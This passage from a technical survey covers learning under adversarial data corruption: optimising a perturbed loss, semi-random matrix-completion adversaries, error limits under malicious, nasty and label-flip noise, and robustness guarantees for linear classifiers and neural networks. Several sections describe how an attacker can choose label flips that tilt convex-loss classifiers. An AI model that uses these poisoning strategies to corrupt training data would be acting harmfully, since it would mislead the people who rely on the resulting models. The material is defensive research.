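An attacker who changes the data changes the loss function. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of the examples changes the average loss by at most 0.01 for any weights. In *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018) study how large such an error can be before an optimiser can no longer find the minima of the true loss. Their optimiser has access only to an observed loss f, which is everywhere within ν of a smooth true loss F.

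A small bound ν on the error in the loss doesn't limit the error in the gradient. Suppose the true loss is w² and the observed loss is w² + 0.001·sin(10,000w). The sine term changes the loss by at most 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. The observed loss therefore has a false local minimum about every 0.0006 between −5 and 5. Gradient descent with very small steps would stop in one of them almost immediately.

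Smoothing almost removes the ripple. The optimiser minimises the average of f(w + z) instead of f(w), where each coordinate of z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.001, the average of w² is w² + 0.000001, so the true minimum stays at zero. The peaks and troughs of the ripple almost cancel, making it about 10²² times smaller.

The optimiser can estimate the slope of the smoothed loss from values of f alone. It draws a random z, computes

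z · (f(w + z) − f(w)) / σ²

and averages the result over many draws. Jin and colleagues' algorithm uses this average as its gradient and adds small random pushes to escape the saddles of the smoothed loss.

A larger σ removes more of the ripple but blurs the true loss more. The remaining ripple causes a curvature error of about ν/σ², and the blurring causes one of about σ√d if the true curvature changes at a rate of at most 1. The algorithm uses σ = √(ε/d), which keeps both errors below about √ε as long as ν is no larger than about ε^1.5/d.

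Smoothing does not offer the same protection against Byzantine workers. The ripple is an error in one fixed loss, but a Byzantine worker can choose a new false gradient at every step. Yin and colleagues point out that averaging over nearby points may then not remove the error.

### When a minimum is identifiable but too hard to find

Jin and colleagues proved that the tolerance of order ε^1.5/d is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for any algorithm that makes a polynomial number of queries. A query is a request for the observed loss at one point, and "polynomial" means that the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of d and 1/ε. With unlimited queries, the tolerance rises to order ε^1.5, and no algorithm works when the error is larger. The table gives the thresholds for ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Minimum" here means a point with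 a gradient below 0.01 and no curvature below −0.1.

| Error in the loss, ν | Can an algorithm find a minimum of the true loss? |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.000001 | Yes, efficiently, by smoothing with σ ≈ 0.003 |
| From 0.000001 to 0.001 | Yes, but only with more than a polynomial number of queries |
| Above 0.001 | No, in the worst case |

The best earlier result tolerated an error of order ε²/d⁸, which is 10⁻²⁸ here.

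Yin and colleagues' sine wave shows where the power of 1.5 comes from. A wave of height ε^1.5 can have a curvature of −√ε at its crests. A completely flat observed loss stays within ε^1.5 of this wave, so an optimiser given only the flat loss can't tell crests from troughs.

In the middle range, the observed loss contains enough information to locate a minimum, but Jin and colleagues' method for finding it searches a grid over the whole space. With 1,000 weights, even a grid with two values per weight has about 10³⁰¹ points.

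The proof that no efficient method exists uses a true loss whose minimum lies in a secret direction. The observed loss is a plain bowl wherever a point's component along that direction is small, and the true loss differs from the bowl there by only about 1/d, where d is the number of weights. When d is large, this region includes almost every point. With 1,000 weights, fewer than one random point in a billion lies far enough along the secret direction for the observed loss to differ from the bowl. An optimiser that isn't given the direction therefore keeps getting values from the bowl, whose centre isn't a minimum of the true loss.

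If the attacker replaces 1% of the examples, ν can be as large as 0.01. The best guarantee any algorithm could then give is an ε of about 0.05. With 1,000 weights, efficient algorithms can guarantee only an ε of about 4.6, which is useless if slopes never exceed 1. These figures assume the worst possible error of that size, which an attacker who must work through real examples may not be able to produce.

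Uncorrupted data has the same problem, because the average loss on a sample differs from the average over the whole population. Jin and colleagues derived a formula for the number of examples their method needs to train a single artificial neuron. For 1,000 inputs and an accuracy of 0.01, it gives 10¹⁸. Nobody trains on that much data, so the losses that arise in practice are probably much easier to minimise than the worst case the theory covers.

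### Correct data that creates a bad minimum

An attacker can also create a bad minimum without falsifying anything. In matrix completion, an algorithm fills in a table from some of its entries, for example to predict how each customer of a shop would rate each product. The usual approach gives every row and column a short list of numbers, predicts each entry by multiplying its row's list by its column's, and minimises the squared error on the known entries. This loss isn't convex, but with suitable penalties added, all its local minima give the correct table if every entry is equally likely to be known and enough entries are known.

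Cheng and Ge (2018), in *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary*, start with a random sample of a matrix's entries and let an adversary reveal more correct entries. The extra data ought to help. Similar extra data can also arise without an adversary, since some groups of customers rate more products than others.

In their counter-example, every entry of a square table is 1. The model gives item i a single number uᵢ and predicts uᵢuⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, so it is right if every uᵢ is 1. The adversary divides the items into two halves and reveals about 95% of the entries within each half but leaves only 10% of those between halves. Now suppose that uᵢ is 0.9 in the first half and −0.9 in the second:

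- Within a half, the model predicts 0.81. The error is 0.19, and reducing it means moving the numbers away from zero.
- Between halves, the model predicts −0.81. The error is 1.81, and reducing it means moving the numbers towards zero.

The entries within halves are about 9.5 times as common, and 9.5 × 0.19 is about 1.81, so the two forces cancel. Cheng and Ge proved that the loss also curves upwards in every direction, so this is a local minimum of the training loss. At this minimum, the model gets the sign wrong for half of the table. If all entries were equally likely to be known, the forces would not balance and the numbers would move towards zero. There is a saddle point at zero, from which the loss falls towards the correct answer.

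In this example, the entries the adversary adds make up 81% of all revealed entries. In the family of examples that Cheng and Ge describe, the share is always above 70%. A defence designed for a small corrupted fraction therefore doesn't apply, and checking each entry for errors would find none.

Some methods try to avoid bad minima by starting close to the right answer, which they estimate from the strongest patterns in the known entries. Cheng and Ge's second example makes these methods fail with less extra data. Two patterns generate the true table, and the adversary makes half of the entries twice as likely to be known as the rest. In the known entries, a false pattern has a strength of 8 and the weaker true pattern a strength of 6, so the method starts with the false pattern instead of the weaker true one. Li and colleagues cite later work showing that extra correct measurements can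 also create bad minima in matrix sensing.

### Repairing the balance with weights

In the first counter-example, weighting each entry within a half about a tenth as much as each entry between halves restores the balance and removes the bad minimum. But in general nobody knows which entries the adversary added. Counting the known entries in each row and column doesn't help, because the counts are the same everywhere in both examples.

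Cheng and Ge treat the table as a network, with a point for each row and each column and a link for each known entry. Their algorithm looks for weights on these links that make the network behave like the complete one, in which every entry is known and every row is linked to every column. Whatever numbers are assigned to the points, the weighted sum of the squared differences across the links must be close to the complete network's sum.

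Suitable weights always exist, because the algorithm could give the adversary's entries zero weight and the random ones equal weight. Any other weights that pass the comparison work equally well, so the algorithm doesn't have to find those particular ones. It builds up its weights gradually, adding more where the network is too weakly connected and less where the connections are already strong enough. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of known entries.

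With these weights in the loss, every local minimum gives approximately the correct table, though the proof doesn't guarantee exact recovery. The theorem also requires a share of known entries that grows with the sixth power of the rank, so for rank 10 and a relative squared error of 0.1, it covers only tables with more than 100 million rows and columns.

A convex version of matrix completion doesn't need the repair. It picks the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a convex stand-in for rank, from all tables that match the known entries. An extra correct entry rules out some wrong tables but never the true one, so if the true table had the smallest nuclear norm before the adversary acted, it still does afterwards. This method is often too slow for large tables, so people use the non-convex loss despite its false minima.

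## How much accuracy bounded label corruption must cost

An optimiser that escapes every false minimum may still end with a poor model, because corrupted data can fit two labelling rules equally well. The learner then can't determine which rule is correct, even with more data or computing time. Learning theorists have worked out how much accuracy a learner loses this way when an adversary may corrupt a share η of the examples.

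### Two truths, one data set

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studied malicious noise, where each example is clean with probability 1 − η and otherwise an adversary may supply any input with any label. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced a stronger adversary, who sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. Both adversaries control a share η of the sample on average.

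Suppose two rules agree on every input except x*, which makes up one ninth of the clean data. A learner receives 1,000 examples, of which a malicious adversary controls 100. About 100 of the 900 clean examples are copies of x*, and the adversary sends 100 more copies with the wrong label. Whether the true label is +1 or −1, the learner sees about 100 copies with each label, plus about 800 examples on which the two rules agree. Whichever label the learner picks for x*, it will be wrong on a ninth of new inputs in one of the two cases.

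If x* has probability p, the two data sets look the same when true and false copies are equally common:

(1 − η)p = η, so p = η/(1 − η)

For η = 10%, the unavoidable error is 11.1%.

A nasty adversary does more harm by corrupting the same share of examples, because each replacement removes a true label as well as adding a false one. If x* now accounts for 200 of the 1,000 examples, the adversary can flip 100 of their labels. This again leaves 100 examples with each label, and the unavoidable error is 2η, or 20%. Since this adversary changed only labels, the limit of 2η also applies to label flipping.

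A learner with unlimited computing time can get arbitrarily close to both limits by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Against nasty noise, the true rule disagrees with at most about 10% of the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. The clean sample differs from the corrupted one in at most 10% of its examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most 20% of the clean sample. Against malicious noise, the chosen rule makes at most 100 mistakes, so it misclassifies at most 100 of the 900 clean examples, or 11.1%. These percentages carry over to new inputs only if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. For linear classifiers without a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of weights.

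Learners that see examples of only one class tolerate far less corruption. Kearns and Li considered rules of the form "all of these features are present" over n yes-or-no features. To reach an error of ε with high confidence from positive examples alone, a learner needs a malicious noise rate below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is 0.1%. The adversary can take an input that the true rule excludes and send it as often as similar inputs that the rule accepts, and the learner has no negative examples to help it tell them apart.

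### What a coin toss saves

The argument about x* assumes that the learner always gives x* the same label. A learner that picks the label by coin toss each time x* appears is wrong only half the time, whichever label is correct, which halves the error in both examples. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for randomised rules, but a coin toss halves the error even in their own construction. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the halved limit on malicious noise.

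*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) derives the lowest error that randomised learners can guarantee. The table gives the limits for η = 10%.

| What the adversary does | One fixed label per input | Randomised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 20% | 10% |
| Label flips only | 20% | 10% |

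Knowing how often each input should occur helps against nasty noise, and a clean sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to estimate these frequencies well enough to help. Such a sample can reduce the worst-case error from 15% to 10%.

The result for label flips has a short derivation. Suppose a classifier answers +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2, where h(x) is between −1 and 1. Its chance of disagreeing with a rule c at x is then (1 − c(x)h(x))/2. If the adversary has flipped a share η of the true rule's labels, the average of c(x)y is 1 − 2η, where c is the true rule and y is the observed label. Suppose also that h is chosen so that the average of c(x)h(x) equals the average of c(x)y for every rule c in the class. The two averages then match for the true rule, even though the learner doesn't know which rule that is, so the classifier's error is (1 − (1 − 2η))/2 = η. Researchers on algorithmic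 fairness call this matching of averages multiaccuracy, and Blanc showed that it is essentially equivalent to optimal learning under label flips.

In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues had reduced the error under malicious noise to 6/7 of the deterministic limit, or 9.5% here. They could halve that limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. Blanc's method needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension and outputs a random mixture of majority votes, each among up to seven rules from the class. Mixing the rules themselves isn't always enough, so a learner restricted to linear classifiers can't always reach these rates. No single algorithm can be optimal against both malicious noise and label flips, although the method for malicious noise still guarantees 15% error against label flips.

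The deterministic limits also depend on a single input making up a large share of the data. If every input is rare, the learner can toss one coin per input in advance and keep the results. The unlucky tosses average out, so the resulting fixed classifier does about as well as the randomised one. Large image collections rarely contain the same photograph thousands of times, so the randomised column applies to them.

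### When computing time is limited

Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractically long time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two adversaries for learners that must run in polynomial time. If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is hardly harder. Any efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one with an error of about

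1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. For η = 10% and ε = 11.1%, this gives 20.2%, almost exactly the deterministic limit for nasty noise.

If the input distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, Blanc and colleagues constructed a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The rules are built from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so the result doesn't imply such a gap for linear classifiers.

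The efficient algorithm in that construction exploits inputs that appear with both labels, because at least one copy must come from the adversary. A malicious adversary can't delete clean examples, so it leaves these contradictions in the data, while a nasty adversary can hide them by removing the true copy.

For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with opposite labels), malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two in the noise rate. A malicious adversary can imitate one nasty replacement by adding two examples, one that contradicts the true example and so cancels it, and the false example that the nasty adversary would have inserted. Logistic regression doesn't ignore contradictory pairs, because adding one pulls the input's score towards zero.

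Efficient methods that work for every input distribution usually tolerate much less noise than the limits allow. Kearns and Li found a general way to make an efficient learner tolerate malicious noise at a rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples it needs without noise. For s = 1,000, that is about 0.7%. Servedio considers this hard to improve for most interesting classes unless the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the uniform one. For linear classifiers, better algorithms exist under such assumptions, and *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) shows that one of them tolerates nasty noise at nearly the best possible rate.

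### Measuring a classifier against OPT

Agnostic learning does not assume that a rule in the chosen model class produced the clean labels. It compares a learner's error with OPT, the lowest misclassification rate of any model in that class on the corrupted distribution. Ideally, the learner's error is at most OPT + ε for any small ε.

A rule can reach OPT without recovering the true labels. In the nasty example, x* has 100 copies with each label, so both rules misclassify 10% of the corrupted data and both reach OPT. On the true labels, however, one rule makes no errors and the other is wrong 20% of the time. In general, if the adversary flips a share η of the labels, a model's error on the true labels is at most η more than its error on the corrupted ones.

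Minimising the logistic loss can give a linear classifier an error as high as 1 − OPT, the worst that Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) report for this loss in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*. In the earlier example of ten far flips among 100 points, OPT is 10%, but the trained model disagrees with 90% of the labels in the corrupted dataset.

Theorists therefore make assumptions about the inputs. The results below concern linear classifiers without a threshold, on distributions that the literature calls well-behaved. Such data must have some density everywhere near the centre when projected onto any two dimensions, and be neither too concentrated nor too spread out there. Two classifiers whose weight vectors are at an angle θ then disagree on a share of inputs roughly proportional to θ. For the standard normal distribution, which is well-behaved, the share is exactly θ/π.

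### One pattern of flips that defeats every convex loss

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) proved in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that minimising a convex loss can't guarantee an error within a constant factor of OPT, even when the inputs are normally distributed. The attacker flips labels far from the centre of the data. The same flips work against every convex loss that grows with the size of a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim will use.

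The effect appears in a simplified version where points are normally distributed in two dimensions and the true label is the sign of x₂. The attacker replaces the labels of the 2% of points furthest from the centre (beyond a radius of about 2.8) with the sign of x₁. Half of these new labels happen to be correct, so 1% of all labels are false and OPT is 1%.

The simplest convex loss is −y(w·x). For weight vectors of a given length, its average is smallest when w points along the average of y·x. The near points contribute 0.76 to this average in the x₂ direction, and the far points contribute 0.040 in the x₁ direction. The weight vector therefore turns by 0.040/0.76 ≈ 0.052 radians, or 3 degrees, and the classifier gets about 1.7% of the true labels wrong. If the attacker falsifies one label in a million, using the same method at a larger radius, the classifier gets about 2.7 in a million wrong.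 The number of errors per false label grows slowly as corruption becomes rarer.

The problem remains with any other convex loss. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as a mistake gets worse, so a false label far from the boundary always has at least as much weight as an ordinary mistake close to it. Its influence also increases with the length of the input vector.

For normally distributed inputs, the error of the minimiser is at least of order OPT·√ln(1/OPT). With heavier tails, the attacker can corrupt the labels of longer inputs. For some log-concave distributions, whose tails may fall off only exponentially, the error is at least of order OPT·ln(1/OPT). If the probability of an input longer than r shrinks like 1/r^s, with s above 2, the error can be of order OPT^(1 − 1/s).

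### A loss that levels off

To avoid this, the loss must level off for large mistakes, which no convex loss of this kind can do. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the average over all examples of

1 / (1 + e^(y·h/σ))

where h = w·x/‖w‖ is the signed distance of the input from the boundary. This sigmoid-shaped loss is close to 0 for an example well on the correct side and close to 1 for one well on the wrong side. As σ shrinks, the average approaches the share of wrong predictions. For σ = 0.1, the loss is about 5,500 times steeper at the boundary than at a distance of 1, so flipping a far label has almost no effect on the gradient.

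Since the loss isn't convex, SGD could in principle stop at a bad stationary point. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that all stationary points lie close to the line through w*, the weight vector of the best classifier. Suppose the current w is at an angle θ to w*. Their decision boundaries cross at the centre of the data. The points that contribute most to the gradient lie in a narrow band, about σ wide, along the current boundary. Nearly all of these points belong to the positive class on one side of the crossing and to the negative class on the other, so their contributions add up and turn w towards w*.

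Two groups of points oppose this turn:

- Some correctly labelled points in the band lie beyond the true boundary. They are all near the crossing, and their total pull is at most of order (σ/θ)². It is small if θ is several times σ.
- The falsely labelled points have a total pull of at most order √(OPT/σ), which is small if σ is a large multiple of OPT.

When both conditions hold, the gradient's norm exceeds a fixed constant, so w can't be a stationary point. SGD can therefore converge only to a point in a narrow cone around w* or −w*. Classifiers near −w* are wrong on almost all inputs, and reversing their answers corrects them. The width of each cone is proportional to σ. If σ is a suitable multiple of OPT, every classifier in the cone around w* has an error of order OPT.

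A smaller σ would narrow the cone but would also expose the gradient to flips near the boundary. If inputs are normally distributed and the attacker flips the 1% of labels closest to the true boundary, the false labels fill a band that extends 0.0125 on each side of the boundary. With σ = 0.001, nearly every point that affects the gradient at w* would have a false label.

The user doesn't know OPT in advance, so the full method tries several values of σ and keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes on fresh data. The method needs about d/ε⁴ examples for d weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1,000 weights and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹¹ examples.

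### How correct labels can tilt logistic regression

The bound for all convex losses leaves open how large the error can be with the logistic loss. Ji and colleagues constructed a well-behaved distribution, with all inputs in a small region around the centre, on which the logistic minimiser has an error of at least order √OPT. This matches an upper bound that earlier work proved for gradient descent.

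In their construction, the true label is the sign of x₁. For OPT = 1%, it has these parts:

- Two small squares contain the false labels, 1% of the data, at a distance of about 0.7 from the boundary.
- Two strips, each 0.1 wide and with 10% of the data, run along the boundary. One lies just to its right in the upper half of the plane, and the other just to its left in the lower half. All their labels are correct.
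- The remaining 79% have correct labels and are symmetric about the x₁ axis, so they favour the true boundary.

Without false labels, the logistic loss would keep falling as the weights grew. For weights of length r, the false labels add a loss of order OPT·r, while correctly labelled points near the boundary add a loss of order 1/r. At r = 30, for example, a correctly labelled point 0.05 from the boundary has a score of 1.5 and still has a loss of 0.2. The sum of the two terms is smallest when r is of order 1/√OPT.

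Many points in the strips are this close to the boundary. Turning the weight vector slightly towards x₂ increases the scores of the points in both strips, so the minimiser turns by an angle of order √OPT. The false labels also turn it towards x₂, but they are too few to account for a turn of this size. They mainly stop the weights from growing, and the correct labels in the strips then cause most of the turn.

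The example requires a density that changes abruptly with direction. If the density changes smoothly, logistic regression reaches an error of order OPT on bounded inputs. With normal inputs, the error is of order OPT·ln(1/OPT), slightly above the lower bound that holds for every convex loss.

### Repairing the tilt with a second step

Ji and colleagues also found a repair that works without the smoothness condition. Their second step uses the hinge loss without a margin, max(0, −y(w·x)), which is zero for every correctly classified example. Points in the strips then no longer pull on the weights once they are on the right side. The method has two phases:

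1. Run logistic regression and keep only the direction of the result, as a vector v of length 1. Its angle to the best classifier is of order √OPT.
2. Starting from v, run SGD on the hinge loss. Whenever the model misclassifies an example, add a small multiple of y·x to the weights. After each step, move the weights back, if necessary, to the region where w·v is at least 1.

The hinge loss needs this restriction because zero weights would otherwise achieve the lowest possible loss. The condition on w·v keeps the problem convex, while requiring w to have a length of at least 1 would not. The first phase ensures that the region contains a vector that points in the best direction and is not much longer than 1.

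The second phase visits at least one classifier whose expected error is of order OPT + ε on bounded inputs, or OPT·ln(1/OPT) + ε if large inputs are exponentially rare. This takes about d/ε² examples, or 10⁷ for d = 1,000 weights and ε = 0.01, compared with 10¹¹ for the sigmoid loss. These guarantees are consistent with the lower bound for convex losses, which concerns the unrestricted minimiser of a single loss on unbounded inputs. Ji and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of convex steps can reach an error of order OPT on unbounded inputs.

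The table compares the rates at OPT = 1%, leaving out ε and all constant factors.

| Method | Inputs | Order of the error | At OPT = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single convex loss | Normal | At least OPT·√ln(1/OPT) | 2.1% |
| Any single convex loss | Some log-concave distributions | At least OPT·ln(1/OPT) | 4.6% |
| Any single convex loss | Some heavy-tailed distributions, s = 2.5 | At least OPT^0.6 | 6.3% |
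| Logistic loss | Some bounded distributions with abrupt changes in density | At least √OPT | 10% |
| Logistic loss | Bounded, smooth density | At most OPT | 1% |
| Logistic loss, then hinge loss | Bounded | At most OPT | 1% |
| Logistic loss, then hinge loss | Large inputs exponentially rare | At most OPT·ln(1/OPT) | 4.6% |
| SGD on the sigmoid loss | Any well-behaved distribution | At most OPT | 1% |

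The constants are too large for the last column to predict actual error. The lower bound for the logistic loss is √OPT/(60π), which is only 0.05% at OPT = 1% and exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. With normal inputs, the lower bound proved for all convex losses exceeds OPT only when OPT is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee for the sigmoid loss is also uninformative for normal inputs unless OPT is below about one in a billion. These theorems establish how the error scales as corruption becomes rare, but experiments are needed to determine which method does best when 1% of labels are flipped.

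### The price of getting closer to OPT

If OPT is 10%, an error of twice OPT is 20%, which may be too high. On log-concave inputs, known algorithms can reach OPT + ε, but their running time is d raised to a power that grows with 1/ε. If that power were exactly 1/ε, a model with 1,000 weights would need 10³⁰ steps for ε = 0.1 and 10³⁰⁰ for ε = 0.01.

This seems unavoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite lower bounds of the same form for normally distributed inputs. Like the bound for matrix sensing, these cover only algorithms that learn from averages over the data. Ji and colleagues cite an intermediate result from 2015, an algorithm that reaches an error of (1 + μ)·OPT + ε in polynomial time for any fixed μ above zero. An error of 1.1 times OPT is therefore feasible in theory, at least on suitable inputs, although the classifier it produces isn't linear.

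Without assumptions about the inputs, finding a classifier that does even slightly better than guessing is computationally hard in the worst case, even if some linear classifier fits most of the labels. Other simple classes also appear to be hard to learn. Servedio notes that an efficient agnostic learner for rules of the form "all of these features are present" would also yield an efficient learner for rules that combine many such conditions with "or", which seem hard to learn even with clean labels.

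Learning is hard here because the adversary chooses which labels to flip, not because of how many labels are false. If every label is instead flipped independently with the same probability, and that probability is below 50%, efficient algorithms can learn linear classifiers to any desired accuracy on any input distribution. Their running time grows as the probability approaches 50%.

### Neurons that output a number

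Convex methods do better when the model outputs a number instead of a class. A ReLU neuron, a common building block of neural networks, outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2020 result that convex surrogates are enough to reach an error of order OPT + ε for a single ReLU neuron on well-behaved inputs. This contrasts sharply with their own result for classifiers.

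A likely reason for the difference is that the two problems count errors differently. For a classifier, a distant false label affects a convex loss more than a near one but adds no more to OPT. For a ReLU neuron, OPT is usually the lowest average squared error. If the attacker changes a correct output of 10 to 0, that example adds 100 to the best neuron's total squared error, whereas changing a 1 to a 0 adds only 1. A distant corruption therefore raises OPT as well as the training loss, so the attacker gains less from it relative to OPT.

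## Guarantees for neural networks trained on corrupted labels

The bounds for linear classifiers and single neurons don't apply to whole networks, which can fit almost any set of labels. For networks, theorists have proved general theorems that bound a trained network's average error on inputs from some distribution. They have also developed certificates, each of which proves that flipping up to r training labels would not have changed one particular prediction of one trained model.

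### Matching the best linear classifier

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, studied networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by a random sign that stays fixed during training. SGD minimises the logistic loss, using a fresh example at every step. The network may have any width and any starting weights.

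OPT here is again the error of the best linear classifier. Let φ(ρ) be the share of inputs within a distance ρ of that classifier's boundary, and C a measure of how spread out the inputs are. For any ρ below 1, SGD reaches, within a bounded number of steps, a network with an expected error of at most

(4/α) · [OPT · (1 + (C/ρ)(1 + ln(1/OPT))) + φ(ρ)]

If no input lies within ρ of the boundary, φ(ρ) is zero and the error is of order OPT·ln(1/OPT)/ρ. If inputs can lie near the boundary but aren't concentrated there, the best choice of ρ gives an error of order √OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. A linear classifier trained on the logistic loss has a worst-case error of the same order. The bound doesn't depend on the network's width.

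The constants again make the bound weak in practice. With α = 0.1 (as in Frei and colleagues' experiments), a gap of ρ = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound falls below 50% only when OPT is under about 0.07%. The bound also applies to error on test data with the same corruption, not to error on true labels.

The proof compares the length of the weight vector with its alignment to an ideal network, in which every neuron points along the best linear classifier. Correctly labelled examples outside the narrow band push every neuron towards that ideal, because the slope of a leaky ReLU is never below α. Falsely labelled examples push neurons away from it in proportion to the examples' distance from the boundary. As long as the error is well above the bound, the correct labels have the larger effect on average, so the alignment grows steadily. The length grows only like the square root of the number of steps.

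Alignment can never exceed the length of the weight vector, so the error can't stay high for long. With a step size of 0.01 and starting weights near zero, that length is at most about 0.17√T after T steps. If a high error kept increasing the alignment by 0.001 per step, the alignment would exceed this limit by step 30,000, so the error must fall before then.

Starting weights with a larger norm only increase the number of steps in the guarantee. This is compatible with the result of Liu and colleagues, in which plain SGD reached a bad fit after starting from weights trained on random labels. Their networks passed repeatedly over a fixed training set and had little left to learn once they fitted it. The guarantee relies on fresh examples, on which a bad network continues to make mistakes that trigger corrective updates.

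### Whether the network learns the flips

Training on fresh examples also helps explain why the network doesn't memorise the flipped labels, since memorising an example is useless if the network never sees it again. In a small experiment, Frei and colleagues checked this by making 100 passes over a fixed training set, and the results hardly changed.

The inputs in that experiment were two clusters of points in the plane, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a gap between them. A point's true label depended on which side of the vertical axis it was on. Frei and colleagues flipped every label in a band on each side of the gap and 10% of the labels elsewhere. In one version, the bands held about 16% of the points and OPT was 25%. A classifier that learned the bands could have matched 92% of the corrupted labels, but the network matched only about 75%. The network's boundary was almost exactly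 the vertical axis, so it had recovered the true rule.

The network found a straight boundary largely because of its design. Its neurons had no biases (adjustable thresholds), so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplied the output by the same number. Every point on a ray from the origin therefore got the same label. For example, the network had to label (1, 0) and (3, 0) the same way, although only (1, 0) lay in a band of false labels. When Frei and colleagues added biases and trained the output layer too, the network came close to learning the bands from ordinary starting weights, but it again found a straight boundary when the starting weights were much smaller.

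A network with three hidden layers also learned the bands. The paper describes it as having no biases, but it probably had some, because otherwise the argument about rays would apply to it too. Frei and colleagues count learning the bands as better performance because they score the network on corrupted labels. On the true labels, a network that learned the bands would misclassify about 16% of the points, while the straight boundary would misclassify none.

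### Stopping early, or fitting everything

Frei and colleagues' guarantee holds at some step during training, not necessarily the last. In practice, they kept the network with the lowest error on 10,000 validation examples. They also cite a 2019 analysis of early training on clustered data with some labels switched. That analysis applies only to very wide networks with large starting weights and a squared loss, and it doesn't bound the error on new data.

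A small linear example shows why stopping early can help and why fitting every false label can be harmless. Suppose 100 training inputs each have one shared coordinate, equal to the true label (+1 or −1), and one private coordinate, equal to 1 for that input and 0 for all others. An attacker flips ten labels. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero weights, eventually fits all 100 labels, including the false ones. The shared coordinate ends with a weight of 80/101, or about 0.79, and the weights on the private coordinates make up the difference.

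A new input has none of these private coordinates, so the model's output is 0.79 times the true label and always has the right sign. Theorists call this benign overfitting. The attacker would need to flip at least 50 labels to spoil the predictions on new inputs.

An exact copy of a mislabelled input shares its private coordinate, so the model eventually gives the copy the false label. Early stopping helps because the shared coordinate affects all 100 examples, and the model learns it much faster than the private ones. With a step size of 0.001 on half the sum of squared errors, the model learns 90% of the shared pattern in 22 steps, but gives the copy its true label until about step 587.

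Whether to stop training early depends on how closely new inputs resemble individual mislabelled ones. In high dimensions, each input may have enough directions it doesn't share with others for the network to fit flipped labels with little effect on its predictions elsewhere. In low dimensions, inputs lie closer together, so fitting a false label also changes predictions for nearby inputs. An attacker can also choose to flip the labels of training inputs that closely resemble inputs the network will receive in use.

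Frei and colleagues prove their bound without regularisation, and infer that SGD itself favours simple solutions. They cite a 2020 result for extremely wide networks in which regularisation helps. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2020 result is for labels flipped at random and networks tested on clean labels.

### Whether extreme width is a weakness

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a less comfortable conclusion about width. They studied ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random starting weights and a single pass of SGD. They assumed that an infinitely wide version of the network could separate the clean data with a margin ρ. This is more general than data that a linear classifier can separate, but the corruption must be small. For n training examples, their theorems cover three cases:

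- **Larger changes to inputs:** each change may be fairly large, but all the changes together may add up to only about ρ²√n. The network's width must stay below a ceiling, which falls to a quarter when the total doubles.
- **Tiny changes to inputs:** every input may change, but the limit on each change shrinks as the network gets wider.
- **Flipped labels:** each label flips with a small probability β. Leaving out other factors, β must be below 1/m for a network with m neurons.

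In the third case the flips are random, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who picks the most harmful ones. The expected number of flips can be only of order √n, ignoring the margin and logarithmic factors. That is about 245 labels out of 60,000, or 0.4%, and about 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%.

The proof uses the fact that flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly the model's score, as in linear classifiers. Random flips therefore add β times the score to the average loss, and β must be small enough to limit this term. The theorem also requires a very wide network. With ρ = 0.1, the width must be of order 1/ρ⁸, or 100 million neurons, before logarithmic factors.

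Wang and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clean data, wider networks were always more accurate. On poisoned data, accuracy rose with width, levelled off and then fell in all three cases. The theorems don't explain the fall. They give no guarantee for networks that are too wide, but they don't prove that such networks fail, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

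Frei and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between networks with 1,000 neurons and networks with 100,000. Their data had only two dimensions and followed a nearly linear rule, so this is weak evidence about image classifiers. Their theorem holds for any width because it guarantees only that the network will approach the best linear classifier, which may perform poorly on images.

### Certificates from random flips

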